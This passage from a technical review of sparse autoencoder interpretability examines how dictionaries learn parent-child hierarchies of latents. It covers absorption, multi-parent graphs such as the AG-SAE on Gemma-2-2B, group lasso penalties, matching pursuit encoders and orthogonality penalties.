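Even without grandparent links, these graphs are far from trees, except for the H-SAE's, which is a tree by design. On CLIP, the nested-sparsity SAE has about 3,200 more links than a tree would need, but many of the extra parents could be near-copies of other parents. For about 1,700 of its latents, the overlap with the closest sibling exceeds 0.5, meaning that both are active on more than half of the images where either is active. This overlap averages 0.07 at the top level but 0.49 at the next level down, so a third-level latent could easily have two parents that represent nearly the same concept.

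The EWG-SAE has the most parents per child on CLIP, but its hierarchy was no better than the TopK SAE's and often slightly worse, so a high parent count does not indicate a richer hierarchy. The TopK SAE did well on specificity and sibling similarity, but its parents and children had inconsistent strengths. The nested-sparsity SAE was the only design with a substantial hierarchy beyond two levels, with 1,147 latents at the third level or deeper on CLIP, compared with 80 for TopK. However, its children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance.

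The H-SAE shows that latents can fire together without being a real parent and child. Its gate ensures that children fire only with their parents, yet the children were almost never more specific than the parents, and many had no recognisable meaning. MCS can mislead in the opposite direction, by linking latents that rarely fire together. When Grandien and colleagues used it to build a graph of about 500 latents for the MP-SAE on CLIP, a parent was active on average on only 12 per cent of its child's activations. The children were more specific in 3 per cent of the links, compared with 94 per cent when they applied the same measure of specificity to the known hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

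Some links are hard to classify as true or false. One CLIP latent for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Billiards is probably there only because CLIP learned from captions that use "pool" for both the game and a body of water, so the link is real in the model but isn't a sensible generalisation. Another latent, for birds against an open sky, has children for the moon and for plants, which appear to be there only because they occur in similar pictures.

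Grandien and colleagues also identify "soft" absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child becomes stronger. It appeared in a substantial number of parent–child groups in every design. A rule that rejects weak parents to avoid stray activations would therefore also reject real parents weakened by their children.

The trends were similar across all three image representations, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the SAE's training matters more than the model it is applied to. Gemma 4 is the closest of the three to a language model, but the test used only image positions. The results may not hold for text, where one token can carry information about several earlier words.

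### Removing indirect links

Another approach is to ask whether a proposed parent still helps predict the child once we know about the other latents. Suppose that latents are simply on or off, and that a child C is always accompanied by both A and B. After a linear regression has accounted for A, the remaining covariance between C and B is

P(C) × [1 − P(B | A)]

For "corgi", with A as "dog" and B as "animal", this is exactly zero, so the grandparent link disappears. For "puppy", with B as "young animal", it is 0.9 × P(puppy), so the second parent remains. The calculation again checks whether one parent already implies the other.

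*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* applies this idea to public SAEs for Google's Gemma models. It uses nodewise LASSO, which predicts each latent's activation from the others and sets most of the weights to zero. The nonzero weights become the links of a graph. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* shows that this procedure recovers the correct graph for large samples of normally distributed variables if the graph is sparse. In the SAEs, the links were stable across samples and often connected latents with related meanings. Neither decoder similarity nor plain correlation explained them well.

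*Preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a LessWrong post that appears to use the same method, reports results for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 27B. It selects likely neighbours by correlation, runs the regressions on 30 samples, and compares the results with shuffled data. It found 57,047 links in at least two samples, compared with about 1,981 expected by chance, but only 302 in all 30. Most of the smallest groups of linked latents were duplicates, while some larger ones collected possessive pronouns or forms of "to be".

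The post lists several reasons for caution: SAE activations are not normally distributed, the initial selection by correlation limits which links the method can find, and stability across samples of one dataset doesn't show that a latent is faithful to the model. Near-copies also make parents harder to find. If two near-copies both represent "dog", the regression may choose one in some samples and the other in the rest, so neither link to "puppy" looks stable.

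The links also have no direction. In a chain, "corgi" should stay linked to "dog" and "dog" to "animal", but the graph can't show which concept in each pair is more general. Coverage can supply the direction afterwards.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) separates direct links from frequent firing more explicitly, though its subject is groups of latents that jointly represent a curved structure. It sets s_i to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fits an Ising model, originally a model of magnets:

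P(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

The first sum is over pairs of latents. The term h_i accounts for how often latent i fires, and J_ij accounts for its direct interaction with latent j. A latent that fires everywhere should therefore have a large h and weak links. But h_i corrects only for overlap explained by how often the latent fires. Latent 3098 is inactive on 80 per cent of the text. If it is still active on every token where a particular child latent fires, the model could give the pair a strong link.

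### Alternative parents fail the same tests

All the coverage tests assume that a real parent is present whenever its child is, which is false by definition for alternative parents. In the running example, each type covers only a tenth of red entities, so it fails even a lenient threshold. The reconstruction condition also rejects these types, because each is as common among red things as among others, so the directions of "apple" and "car" don't help a probe for "red". These rejections are correct, but they don't record where "red" can occur.

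A test for alternative parents would have to consider them together:

P(at least one proposed parent is active | child)

Grandien and colleagues use the reverse of this when they ask whether at least one child is active when the parent is. Suppose half of the uses of "French" describe people, 40 per cent describe cities and 10 per cent describe wines. No single category reaches 0.9, but together they cover every case. We would also need a baseline, since a large enough set of latents covers anything. If people, cities and wines together make up 12 per cent of all tokens, full coverage of "French" is strong evidence that the set is meaningful.

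In the running example, even this test detects no link for "red". The ten types together cover every red entity, but they cover every other entity too, so the result is no higher than the baseline. Conditional dependence shows no link either, because colour and type are independent. Activation statistics therefore can't distinguish an attribute that combines freely with every category from a concept that occurs alongside them by chance.

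## Can a dictionary learn several parents for each latent?

An SAE can learn several parents for a latent if they are joint parents, such as "dog" and "young animal" for "puppy". The main example is the Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE), which Shen and colleagues described in a preprint of September 2026. It allows each latent up to three parents and trains the dictionary and the graph together. On Gemma-2-2B, nearly a quarter of the latents that have a parent have more than one. But some of these may be merged latents rather than concepts, and two of the three tests used to support the links closely resemble the rules that selected those links.

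### Scoring a whole set of parents

For Gemma-2-2B, the AG-SAE has four banks, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each bank reconstructs the activation on its own, like the levels of Luo and colleagues' HSAE. A latent's parents can come from any bank, and no gate enforces the links.

For each latent c, a search narrows the possible parents to 12 and tries every set P of one, two or three of them, which makes 298 sets. A set must pass three conditions. The first is activation coverage:

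P(all parents in P active | c active) ≥ 0.40

The second is joint support, which compares what the child adds to the reconstruction with what its parents add:

support = 1 − average of |f_c d_c − Σ f_p d_p|² / average of |f_c d_c|²

Both averages run over the tokens where the child is active. Support is 1 if the parents add up to exactly the child's contribution, and 0 if there are no parents. The threshold must be at least 0.01 and exceed nearly all the scores of random and deliberately wrong parents.

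The third condition is that the child adds something of its own:

added contribution = [E(P) − E(P and c)] / E(nothing)

E is the lowest squared error that the listed latents can reach with one fixed non-negative weight per latent, on tokens where the child and all its parents are active. The result must be at least 0.0003.

A set that passes must also have a support at least 0.001 higher than that of every smaller set it contains, including the empty set, and every other set of the same size. This removes many of the false parents described in the previous section. Suppose that "corgi" contributes an animal component, a dog component and one of its own, all equally strong, and that "dog" contributes the first two. "Dog" alone has a support of 0.67. Adding "animal", the grandparent, counts the animal component twice and lowers the support to 0.33, so "animal" is left out.

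If two banks have almost identical "dog" latents, neither may beat the other by the required 0.001, and "corgi" then gets no parent. If one does, the difference between them may still be tiny.

The graph starts without links. The algorithm repeatedly takes the remaining set with the highest support and adds all of its links at once, unless they would create a cycle.

### Why the parents are usually in another bank

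The support condition has a consequence that Shen and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose that one bank represents puppies without any absorption, so that "dog", "young animal" and "puppy" add the orthogonal unit vectors u, v and w from the earlier example. Then

support = 1 − |w − u − v|² / |w|² = 1 − 3 = −2

and the correct parents fail. If "puppy" instead belongs to a second bank, where it reconstructs puppies by itself with u + v + w, its support is 0.67 with both parents and 0.33 with either one. The method then accepts the pair.

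The trained graph fits this explanation. Of its 9,192 links, 71.80 per cent run from a narrower bank to a wider one and 27.87 per cent run the other way. Only 0.33 per cent, about 30 links, connect latents in the same bank. The AG-SAE's links therefore mostly relate a latent in one bank to several latents in another. As in the HSAE, a common concept can also have a copy in every bank.

### "Red" gets neither parent

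Alternative parents fail these conditions. Suppose again that 40 per cent of red things are fruit and the other 60 per cent are vehicles. "Fruit" and "vehicle" are never active together, so the coverage of the pair is 0. Either one alone passes the coverage condition, because the threshold is only 0.40. But if the directions are orthogonal and equally strong, the support for "vehicle" is

1 − (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) = −0.6

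and for "fruit" it is −0.4. Both lose to the empty set.

As with the earlier coverage tests, the graph therefore does not record where "red" can occur. "Red" could still be a parent of "red wine" if "red wine" has content of its own. Otherwise "red" is an isolated latent, with neither parents nor children.

The support formula also favors parents that fire weakly. If a parent is always active with the child, fires r times as strongly and has a cosine of k with it, its support is 2rk − r². With a cosine of 0.2, a parent that fires as strongly as the child scores −0.6, while one that fires a fifth as strongly scores 0.04. Comparing against wrong parents should raise the threshold, but a weak stray activation could still pass where one as strong as the child's would not.

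### Training the dictionary to fit the graph

Once the graph exists, training adds a structural loss to the usual reconstruction error. For Gemma it is

λ × average of (0.02 L_support + L_comparison + 0.006 L_coverage + 0.0015 L_added)

over all children with parents. The four terms are smooth versions of the selection rules. For example, L_coverage rises when a parent fails to fire on its child's tokens, and L_added rises when less than 15 per cent of the length of the child's direction is its own. Shen and colleagues set λ so that the structural loss supplies about 3 per cent of the gradient.

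To reduce absorption, they also split each child's decoder direction into parts that lie along its parents' directions and a remainder:

d_c = Σ δ_cp d_p + r_c, with every δ_cp ≥ 0

If "puppy" has absorbed both parents, its direction is (u + v + w)/√3. Apart from a negligible correction, the weights on both parents are 0.58 and the remainder is 0.58w. During training, the shared parts move with the parents' directions, and afterwards the pieces combine into a single direction again. In a separate experiment, one round of this realignment lowered a trained SAE's absorption rate from 42.08 to 28.11 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity.

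In another step, the method checks the error that remains when a child and all its parents are active. If this error consistently points in the same direction, the method assigns an existing latent to that direction or creates a new one. Accepted corrections fell from 12,245 in the first cycle to 12 in the last.

The algorithm then rebuilds the whole graph from the revised dictionary and repeats the cycle. It stops when no more than 5 per cent of latents change their parent sets and the overall change in the latents' contributions is at most 10 per cent. In the main experiment, training could also stop when it reached the baseline's budget. The final changes on Gemma were 3.06 and 9.25 per cent.

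Shen and colleagues prove that the graph eventually stops changing if the dictionary converges and no decision lies exactly on a threshold. The proof does not show that the final graph is correct. Training rewards each chosen link for meeting the conditions for being kept in the next round, so a mistaken link could become entrenched.

The revised dictionary seems better for interventions. Shen and colleagues used the leading latent for each first letter to push Gemma towards or away from naming that letter. Removing the latent had an average effect of 3.91 logits, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary SAE, and adding it had an effect of 4.79, compared with 4.22. Further ordinary training from the same starting point did not produce this gain. But the experiment measures how well single latents control spelling, so it does not test whether any latent has the right parents.

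### A toy model with known parents

Shen and colleagues generated data from 24 concepts: eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. A child could occur only if all its parents did. They also listed 32 decoys in advance. Four were concepts that merely tended to occur with a child, 12 were indirect ancestors, and 16 were sets containing only one of a child's two parents.

| Method | Concepts found (of 24) | Correct sets: no parent / one / two (of 8 each) | Decoys rejected (of 32) |
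|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 24 | 8 / 8 / 8 | 32 |
| HSAE | 23 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 25 |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 28 |

The HSAE and the Tree SAE score zero in the two-parent column because they allow only one parent per latent. The decoys also put these designs at a disadvantage, because linking a child to only one of its two real parents counts as an error. The fairest comparison is on the eight concepts with one parent, where both designs found only two correct sets.

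An ordinary SAE also found all 24 concepts, so learning the directions was not the obstacle. Shen and colleagues don't report what happens if their selection procedure builds a graph from that SAE. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the structural training helped in the toy model or the selection rules alone account for the result.

The data also suit the method, because they have as many dimensions as concepts, no noise, and correlated directions for related concepts. None of the decoys is a near-copy or an alternative parent. The correlation matters because, for one parent as strong as its child, support is twice their cosine minus 1, which is positive only when the cosine exceeds 0.5. A toy model with orthogonal components, like the puppy example, would be a harder test.

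### The graph in Gemma

On text from MiniPile, a general collection, the AG-SAE found parents for 7,091 of its 30,720 latents in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. Of these, 5,421 have one parent, 1,239 have two and 431 have three, so 1,670 latents (23.55 per cent of those with parents) have more than one. Of all the latents in the dictionary, 12.09 per cent have children but no parents, and 64.82 per cent have neither.

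Latents with several parents make up 5.4 per cent of the whole dictionary, compared with 1.7 per cent of the noun entries in WordNet 3.0. Having three parents is also far more common among the latents than in WordNet. The figures can differ without either being wrong, because WordNet leaves out most attributes and its links have a narrower meaning.

To check the links, Shen and colleagues sampled 800 latents with one parent, 400 with two and 400 with three. They applied three tests on new tokens:

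- The predictive test checks whether the full parent set predicts the child's contribution better than its subsets and other sets of the same size.
- The redundancy test checks whether the child improves the reconstruction beyond its parents.
- The semantic test has a language model judge whether the relation makes sense.

The table gives the share that passed the semantic test and the share that passed all three.

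| Method | Semantic, one parent (%) | Semantic, several parents (%) | All three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 76.88 | 75.00 | 69.56 |
| Ordinary SAEs, links added afterwards | 69.13 | 58.25 | 40.63 |
| HSAE | 56.88 | none possible | 51.13 |
| Matryoshka SAE, several parents allowed | 30.38 | 35.00 | 25.44 |
| Matryoshka SAE, strongest parent only | 24.25 | none possible | 22.38 |
| Tree SAE | 23.25 | none possible | 18.75 |

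The 69.56 per cent pass rate is an average over a sample in which half the latents have several parents. The separate results imply pass rates of 74 per cent for latents with one parent, 65.5 per cent for those with two and 64.75 per cent for those with three. If those rates hold for the whole graph, about 1,090 of the 1,670 latents with several parents would pass all three tests.

The predictive and redundancy tests largely repeat the rules the AG-SAE uses to select links. The AG-SAE selects a set of parents only if the set beats its subsets and rivals by 0.001, and the predictive test uses the same margin against the same kinds of competitors. It selects a child only if the child adds at least 0.0003, and the redundancy test requires 0.001. No other method in the table filters its links this way, so the AG-SAE's lead over the post-hoc baseline on the predictive test for several parents,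 97.00 to 32.63 per cent, is unsurprising. The tests do use new tokens, and the predictive test fits a weight for each parent, whereas selection uses a plain sum. The results therefore show that the chosen links generalise, but they are poor evidence that the links are better than those of other methods.

The post-hoc baseline could also have been stronger. It links latents by masked cosine similarity with activation strengths and scaling, which performed worst of the four versions Cao and colleagues compared on their Tree SAEs. It also selects each parent separately.

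An ablation addresses this last point. On one fixed dictionary with the same candidates, choosing complete sets instead of separate links raised the pass rate for several parents from 34.80 to 66.13 per cent on the predictive test, and from 31.68 to 64.25 per cent on the predictive and redundancy tests together. One round of dictionary training then raised the combined rate to 69.63 per cent. Most of the total gain came from the selection procedure, which researchers could apply to an existing SAE. But the ablation has no semantic results, so its only evidence comes from the two tests, which resemble the selection rules.

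### How far to trust the semantic judge

The semantic test is the most independent of the three, and it shows a smaller lead for the AG-SAE over the post-hoc baseline than the other two do: 7.75 points for one parent and 16.75 for several. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, wrote the descriptions of the latents and also judged the relations, without being told which method had produced each link. A mistake in its description of a latent would therefore also affect its judgement of that latent's relations.

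The prompts for one parent and for several also differ, so those two columns aren't comparable. For one parent, the judge saw descriptions and example texts and decided whether the child was a subset or a more specific version of the parent. For several, it saw only the descriptions and decided whether the parents together covered the child's meaning. Every parent had to be relevant, but a third parent widens what the set covers, which may be why sets of three passed more often than sets of two (79.25 compared with 70.75 per cent). Sets of three did worse on the other two tests.

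Human judges would provide a useful check. Wittenmayer and colleagues assessed their graphs with a user study, according to Grandien and colleagues. The AG-SAE's evaluation also omits most of Grandien and colleagues' requirements, including that a parent should be at least as active as its child. None of the AG-SAE's stated conditions ensures that a parent fires more often than its child, and with a coverage threshold of 0.40, a parent could fire less than half as often and still pass.

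The overall pattern also appeared in two other settings, although Shen and colleagues give no baseline scores for them. On PubMed, a collection of biomedical abstracts, 24.82 per cent of the Gemma latents with parents had more than one. For Qwen3.5-2B-Base, with two banks instead of four, 32.81 per cent did. In both settings, between 60 and 63 per cent of the sampled latents with several parents passed all three tests.

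### A latent for "appellant"

Shen and colleagues examine one latent in detail, number 7707, which fires on references to the appellant in a lawsuit. They chose it because its legal vocabulary is easy to interpret. The first of its three parents fires on expressions about appeals courts, the second on forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and the third on terms for the parties to a case. The second parent also fires on non-legal uses of "appeal".

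In a test set of 4.9 million tokens, the child was active on 484, and all three parents were active on 442 of those (91.32 per cent coverage). The parents were active together on only six other tokens. Each parent was much broader on its own, with the child active on at most 38 per cent of the tokens where that parent was active.

With fitted weights, the three parents predicted the child's contribution with a score of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. The best pair scored 0.45 and the best single parent 0.25, so each parent improves the prediction. The best alternative set of three scored 0.46. The child's added contribution was 0.062, meaning it removed a further 6.2 per cent of the error that would remain with no latents.

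The close match between the child and the overlap of its parents has two possible explanations. "Appellant" may be a concept with joint parents, in which case it should occur where they all do. The latent may also simply merge the three parents, just as a "red dog" latent fires wherever "red" and "dog" both do. Telling these explanations apart depends on the added contribution.

### Concept or leftover?

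The added-contribution condition excludes a latent that is only the sum of its listed parents. If "red dog" contributes exactly what "red" and "dog" contribute together, the pair doesn't count as its parents. But when a latent contributes more than its listed parents, the condition doesn't distinguish new content from content that belongs to an attribute missing from the parent set.

For example, one bank might have a merged latent for small red dogs, while another has separate latents for "small", "red" and "dog". If "dog" and "red" contribute orthogonal vectors of length 1, and "small" contributes one of length 0.9, the formulas give the following results.

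| Proposed parents | Support | Added contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, red and small | 1.00 | 0 | Rejected as redundant |
| Dog and red | 0.71 | 0.29 | Accepted |
| Dog and small | 0.64 | 0.36 | Loses to "dog and red" |
| Red and small | 0.64 | 0.36 | Loses to "dog and red" |

The method compares each set with smaller sets and sets of the same size, but not with larger ones, so it accepts "dog" and "red" as the parents and treats smallness as what the child itself adds. Likewise, a merged "red dog" latent can enter the graph with a single parent. In real activations, noise could also push the full set above the threshold of 0.0003. The graph may therefore contain merged latents whose parents are all of their components or all but one.

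The added contribution also compares the child only with its parents, although about 50 latents are active on each token in every bank. The 6.2 per cent for "appellant" might be specific to appellants, or it might be something about legal prose that other active latents already supply.

A simple check could start with the remainder r_c, which the AG-SAE already computes. If the remainder of "small red dog" points in the same direction as an existing "small" latent, the child is probably a merger. If the remainder matches no combination of other latents, it could be a concept in its own right. Researchers could then remove only the remainder and see whether the model's answers change.

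The distribution of parents across the banks gives some reason to suspect mixtures. In the narrowest bank, 48.34 per cent of latents with parents have several, and the share falls steadily to 18.90 per cent in the widest. The same decline appeared on PubMed and in Qwen. Chanin and colleagues described hedging, which produces such mixtures and is worse in narrower SAEs. A mixture in a narrow bank could appear to have several parents in the wider banks that separate its components. But the average latent in the narrowest bank also fires eight times as often as one in the widest, so the selection procedure has more tokens on which to detect several parents.

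Another clue is whether a latent reappears in larger dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree elsewhere, when separate words work better. Their theory predicts that larger SAEs, with suitable sparsity, keep the basic concepts that smaller ones recover and add less common ones. In experiments on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features recovered by SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

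The AG-SAE's four banks would make a similar check easy. A latent with several parents in the 2,048-latent bank is more likely to be a concept if each wider bank has a close match for it. Such matches would not be conclusive, because the theory assumes that the SAE can activate about as many latents as there are concepts in the input. If it can activate fewer, a merged latent for a common combination could appear in every bank.

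### Would the same parents appear again?

As of early December 2026, the AG-SAE seems to have no independent replication and no public code. Shen and colleagues don't compare graphs from different random starts. Because the margin between competing parent sets is small, this comparison is important, especially when several banks contain near-copies of the same parent.

Work on another kind of graph suggests that the choice of which latents to keep can be fragile. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studies graphs of how latents in one layer influence those in another, and compares SAEs trained from different random starts. When combinations of one SAE's latents replaced the other's, they reconstructed 85 per cent of the graph on the latents that the other had selected, measured by squared strength. The figure fell to 47 per cent when the first SAE's graph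 kept only its own selected latents. The two SAEs therefore shared much of the underlying information, but their selection of latents was much less stable.

For the AG-SAE, a first test that takes little compute would be to keep the dictionary fixed and repeat the parent selection on different samples of tokens, much as *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* does for its graphs. Retraining from several random starts would be a stronger test. Researchers would then have to match the latents between runs and count how often a matched child keeps all its parents, treating near-copies of a parent as the same parent.

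## Which sparsity rules and dictionary designs avoid copies?

A dictionary can keep a single latent for "red" beneath several categories if that latent may fire whenever at least one of those categories is active. Since 2009, statisticians have had a penalty that works this way, but none of the SAEs described so far uses such a rule. Recent SAE designs change other things, such as how the encoder selects latents or how similar decoder directions may be. Some of these changes help with merging or absorption, but none guarantees one latent for each attribute value.

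### Penalties that follow a hierarchy

The older work concerns sparse coding, which finds the activations for each input by solving an optimisation problem instead of running an encoder once. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arranged the dictionary in a fixed tree and allowed a latent to be active only if all its ancestors are. They enforce this with a penalty on groups of latents, where each group contains one latent and all its descendants:

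penalty = Σ ω_g |f_g|

Here f_g is the vector of activations of the latents in group g, |f_g| is its length, and ω_g is a positive weight. The length has a sharp point at zero, so a strong enough penalty sets a whole group to exactly zero. If the group for "dog" is zero, "corgi" and "poodle" are zero too, because they belong to it. Jenatton and colleagues used the penalty to learn dictionaries for image patches and topic hierarchies for text. Both times, they chose the shape of the tree in advance.

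*Hierarchical Sparse Modeling* (Yan and Bien, 2015) applies the same rule to any DAG. Its main example is a statistical model in which two variables have separate effects and a joint effect, called an interaction. The interaction has both separate effects as parents and can enter the model only if both do. Similarly, "puppy" has both "dog" and "young animal" as parents.

We can use the formula to see how such a penalty would affect absorption. Suppose again that a puppy's activation is u + v + w, where u, v and w are orthogonal unit vectors for "dog", "young animal" and "puppy" respectively. With every weight set to 1, the penalties are as follows.

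| What "puppy" absorbs | L1 cost | Group penalty, both parents listed | Group penalty, only "dog" listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3.83 | 3.41 |
| "Young animal" | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.15 |
| Both parents | 1.73 | 5.20 | 3.46 |

Absorption lowers an L1 penalty at every step. The group penalty discourages absorption only of parents that the hierarchy lists, because it counts "puppy" in those parents' groups as well as its own. If the hierarchy lists only "dog" as a parent of "puppy", absorbing "young animal" still lowers the group penalty from 3.41 to 3.15.

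The penalty that provides this protection also shrinks specific concepts more than general ones, because it penalizes each latent once for itself and once for each of its ancestors. A second parent therefore adds further shrinkage. Yan and Bien show that in a chain, the gap in shrinkage between two latents grows at least exponentially with the distance between them. Where this uneven shrinkage is a problem, they recommend a second penalty, the latent overlapping group lasso. It allows the same sets of active latents but uses different groups, each containing a latent and all its ancestors.

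If a parent and its child both start with a strength of 1, and the penalties have a strength of 0.2 and their usual weights, the first penalty leaves the parent at 0.84 and the child at 0.68, while the second leaves both at 0.8. The second penalty also neither encourages nor discourages absorption in the puppy example, because "puppy" and its parents share one group, and the length of that group's activations is √3 whether all three latents fire or "puppy" fires alone.

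### Overlapping groups

The two penalties differ more when the groups don't come from a hierarchy. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (Obozinski, Jacob and Vert, 2011) extends the 2009 paper that introduced the second penalty, and applies that penalty to breast cancer data. A gene can take part in several biological processes, and the researchers wanted to select all the genes of a process together.

The ordinary group lasso removes groups. If a gene belongs to two groups and the penalty sets one of them to zero, the gene disappears even if the other group stays. Obozinski and colleagues instead write the activations as a sum of vectors, one for each group, and penalise the lengths of those vectors:

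f = Σ v_g, with penalty = the smallest possible Σ ω_g |v_g|

Each v_g must be zero outside its own group. A latent can now be active if at least one of its groups is.

Consider three latents, "fruit" (F), "vehicle" (V) and "red" (R). The table shows which sets can be active under different choices of groups.

| Penalty | Groups | Sets that can be active |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FR, VR | none, F, V, FVR |
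| Latent | FR, VR | none, FR, VR, FVR |
| Ordinary | FR, VR, R | none, F, V, FV, FVR |
| Latent | F, V, FVR | none, F, V, FV, FVR |
| Latent | F, V, FR, VR | none, F, V, FV, FR, VR, FVR |

With the first choice, a red apple is impossible because "red" can be active only with both "fruit" and "vehicle". With the second, a red apple is possible but a green one isn't, since "fruit" can't be active without "red". The third and fourth rows are Yan and Bien's two versions of the hierarchical rule, and they allow the same five sets. The last row forbids only "red" by itself, so "red" can be active with either parent or both.

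The ordinary penalty can't produce the last row, whichever groups we choose. If it allows two sets, it also allows their intersection. Red fruit and red vehicles have only "red" in common, so allowing both would also allow "red" with no parent. The latent penalty instead allows the union of any two allowed sets, so it can allow red fruit and red vehicles without allowing "red" with no parent.

Obozinski and colleagues show that their penalty is equivalent to an ordinary group lasso in which every variable has a duplicate for each group it belongs to. "Red" would have one duplicate with "fruit" and another with "vehicle". Unlike the copies in a tree-gated dictionary, these duplicates share one decoder direction. Each has its own activation, and the reconstruction uses their sum. If "fruit", "vehicle" and "red" all have strength 1 in the same activation vector, the solution with the lowest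 penalty assigns half of the redness to each group.

In the running example, the latent penalty would need 150 groups, 10 for the types alone and 140 for combinations of a type with a colour, size or sentiment. The tree with type at the top and the other attributes directly beneath it has the same number of latents. But with the penalty, the dictionary would still contain only 24 directions, including one for "red".

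### Gates that need all parents or any parent

An SAE could apply similar rules in its encoder, as the Tree SAE does for one parent. An "all" gate lets a child fire only when every listed parent is active, while an "any" gate requires at least one active parent.

Joint parents need an "all" gate, which lets "puppy" fire only when "dog" and "young animal" are both active, so "puppy" can't replace either. With an "any" gate, "puppy" could absorb "young animal" as long as "dog" stayed active. Alternative parents need an "any" gate. If "red" lists all ten types as parents, an "any" gate opens for every entity, while an "all" gate never opens because each entity has only one type.

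A graph with both relations therefore needs a more general gate. Each latent would have a list of alternative parent sets, and its gate would open when every member of at least one set is active. "Puppy" would have one set with two members, and "red" would have ten sets with one member each. The latent group lasso can also express such lists if each group includes the parents' own ancestors.

Unreliable parents also affect the gates differently. Suppose two parents each fire on 90 per cent of the tokens where they should, and miss independently. An "all" gate is then open on 81 per cent of those tokens and an "any" gate on 99 per cent. Requiring a second parent can therefore silence a child more often, which matters for designs like the Tree SAE, which already have many dead latents.

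An "any" gate would use no fewer latents than placing "red" at the top level, since "red" needs only one in either case. The gate would record where "red" can occur and stop the latent from firing where none of its categories is present. This is almost no restriction for an attribute that applies to everything, but it would be a larger one for "French". If people, cities and wines make up 12 per cent of tokens, the gate would be closed on the other 88 per cent. The designer would still have to find the right categories, and the tests on existing dictionaries showed that alternative parents are hard to identify from activations.

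### Selecting latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. Their Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) chooses latents in sequence:

1. It subtracts an offset from the activation vector, which gives the first residual.
2. It selects the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. It uses that dot product as the latent's activation and subtracts the latent's contribution.
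4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on what remains.

After each subtraction, the residual is orthogonal to the direction just used. It isn't guaranteed to be orthogonal to the directions used earlier, though Costa and colleagues observed that it was often nearly orthogonal to all of them. They wanted an encoder suited to "conditional orthogonality", their term for a dictionary in which directions on different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal but those on the same level may overlap. They took the idea from the geometry of Park and colleagues.

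The MP-SAE was tested on artificial data with 20 concepts, 11 of them at the top level and three of those with three children each. When siblings overlapped only slightly, a standard SAE and a BatchTopK SAE absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but pushed sibling directions apart. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the overlap between siblings, though it too got worse when the overlap was high. The data included no concepts with two parents and no attributes that combine freely.

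An experiment with the image-and-text model CLIP is closer to our question because the same content can appear in an image or a caption, so modality acts like a facet. Standard SAEs trained on both kinds of input often learned separate latents for images and text. The MP-SAE had many more latents that fired on both, which suggests fewer copies. But the experiment compared only how strongly each latent fired on images and on text, so it doesn't show that the latent means the same thing in both.

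Results on language were less favourable. Cao and colleagues compared an MP-SAE with TopK, Matryoshka and Tree SAEs on GPT-2 Small. The MP-SAE reconstructed the activations best, but it did significantly worse than the TopK SAE on absorption and feature splitting. Its latents were also more similar to one another, which is a sign of merging, and less interpretable.

The selection rule is a likely explanation. Suppose a red dog has the activation u + v, and the dictionary contains "red" (u), "dog" (v) and a merged latent with the direction (u + v)/√2. The dot products are 1, 1 and 1.41, so the encoder selects the merged latent first, which leaves no residual. Similarly, a "puppy" latent that has absorbed both parents is selected first because its dot product is 1.73, against 1 for each parent. Always selecting the latent with the largest dot product is good for reconstruction, but it favours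 latents that combine concepts wherever the dictionary contains them.

Overlapping attributes cause a second problem. In the earlier example, red has the direction (1, 0), large has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a large red entity is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Both latents should activate at 1. Matching pursuit gives 1.6 to whichever it selects first and 0.64 to the other, leaving an error of length 0.48, so the activation of "red" depends on the order of selection. Costa and colleagues say the design may suit flat or entangled concepts poorly, and they present it as a tool for studying hierarchies rather than a better SAE overall.

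### Penalising similar directions

Copies and mergers both produce decoder directions that resemble one another, so a designer could penalise the resemblance. OrtSAE, an "orthogonal" SAE that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims for separate directions of this kind. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives an explicit formula for a related design, a TopK SAE with the loss

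|x̂ − x| / |x| + λ Σ (d_i · d_j)²

The sum runs over pairs of latents. (The original formula also includes each direction's product with itself, which is constant if all directions have length one.)

If all the values in the running example have orthogonal directions, this sum is zero for a dictionary with one latent per type and one per colour. Adding a "red dog" latent raises the sum to 1, because that latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "red" and "dog". A dictionary that stores only the 80 combinations of type and colour has 640 pairs that share a value, each with a cosine of 0.5, so its sum is 160. The sum penalises exact copies the most for their number, since ten identical "red" latents form 45 pairs and add 45.

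The penalty also discourages absorption. A "puppy" latent with the direction w adds nothing to the penalty, while one that has absorbed both parents adds 0.67. Of the designs in this section, this one most directly favours a single latent for each attribute value, but it would conflict with a tree that copies "red" beneath ten types.

But the attributes in a language model are not all orthogonal, as Kozlowski and Boutyline found for scales such as beauty and softness. In the example of the large red entity, the penalty might turn the "large" direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), at right angles to "red". The reconstruction can still be perfect and "red" still has a single latent, but that latent's activation now depends on size as well as colour. It is 1.6 on large red things and 0.4 on small red things. A large λ could therefore make attributes look more separate in the dictionary than they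 are in the model.

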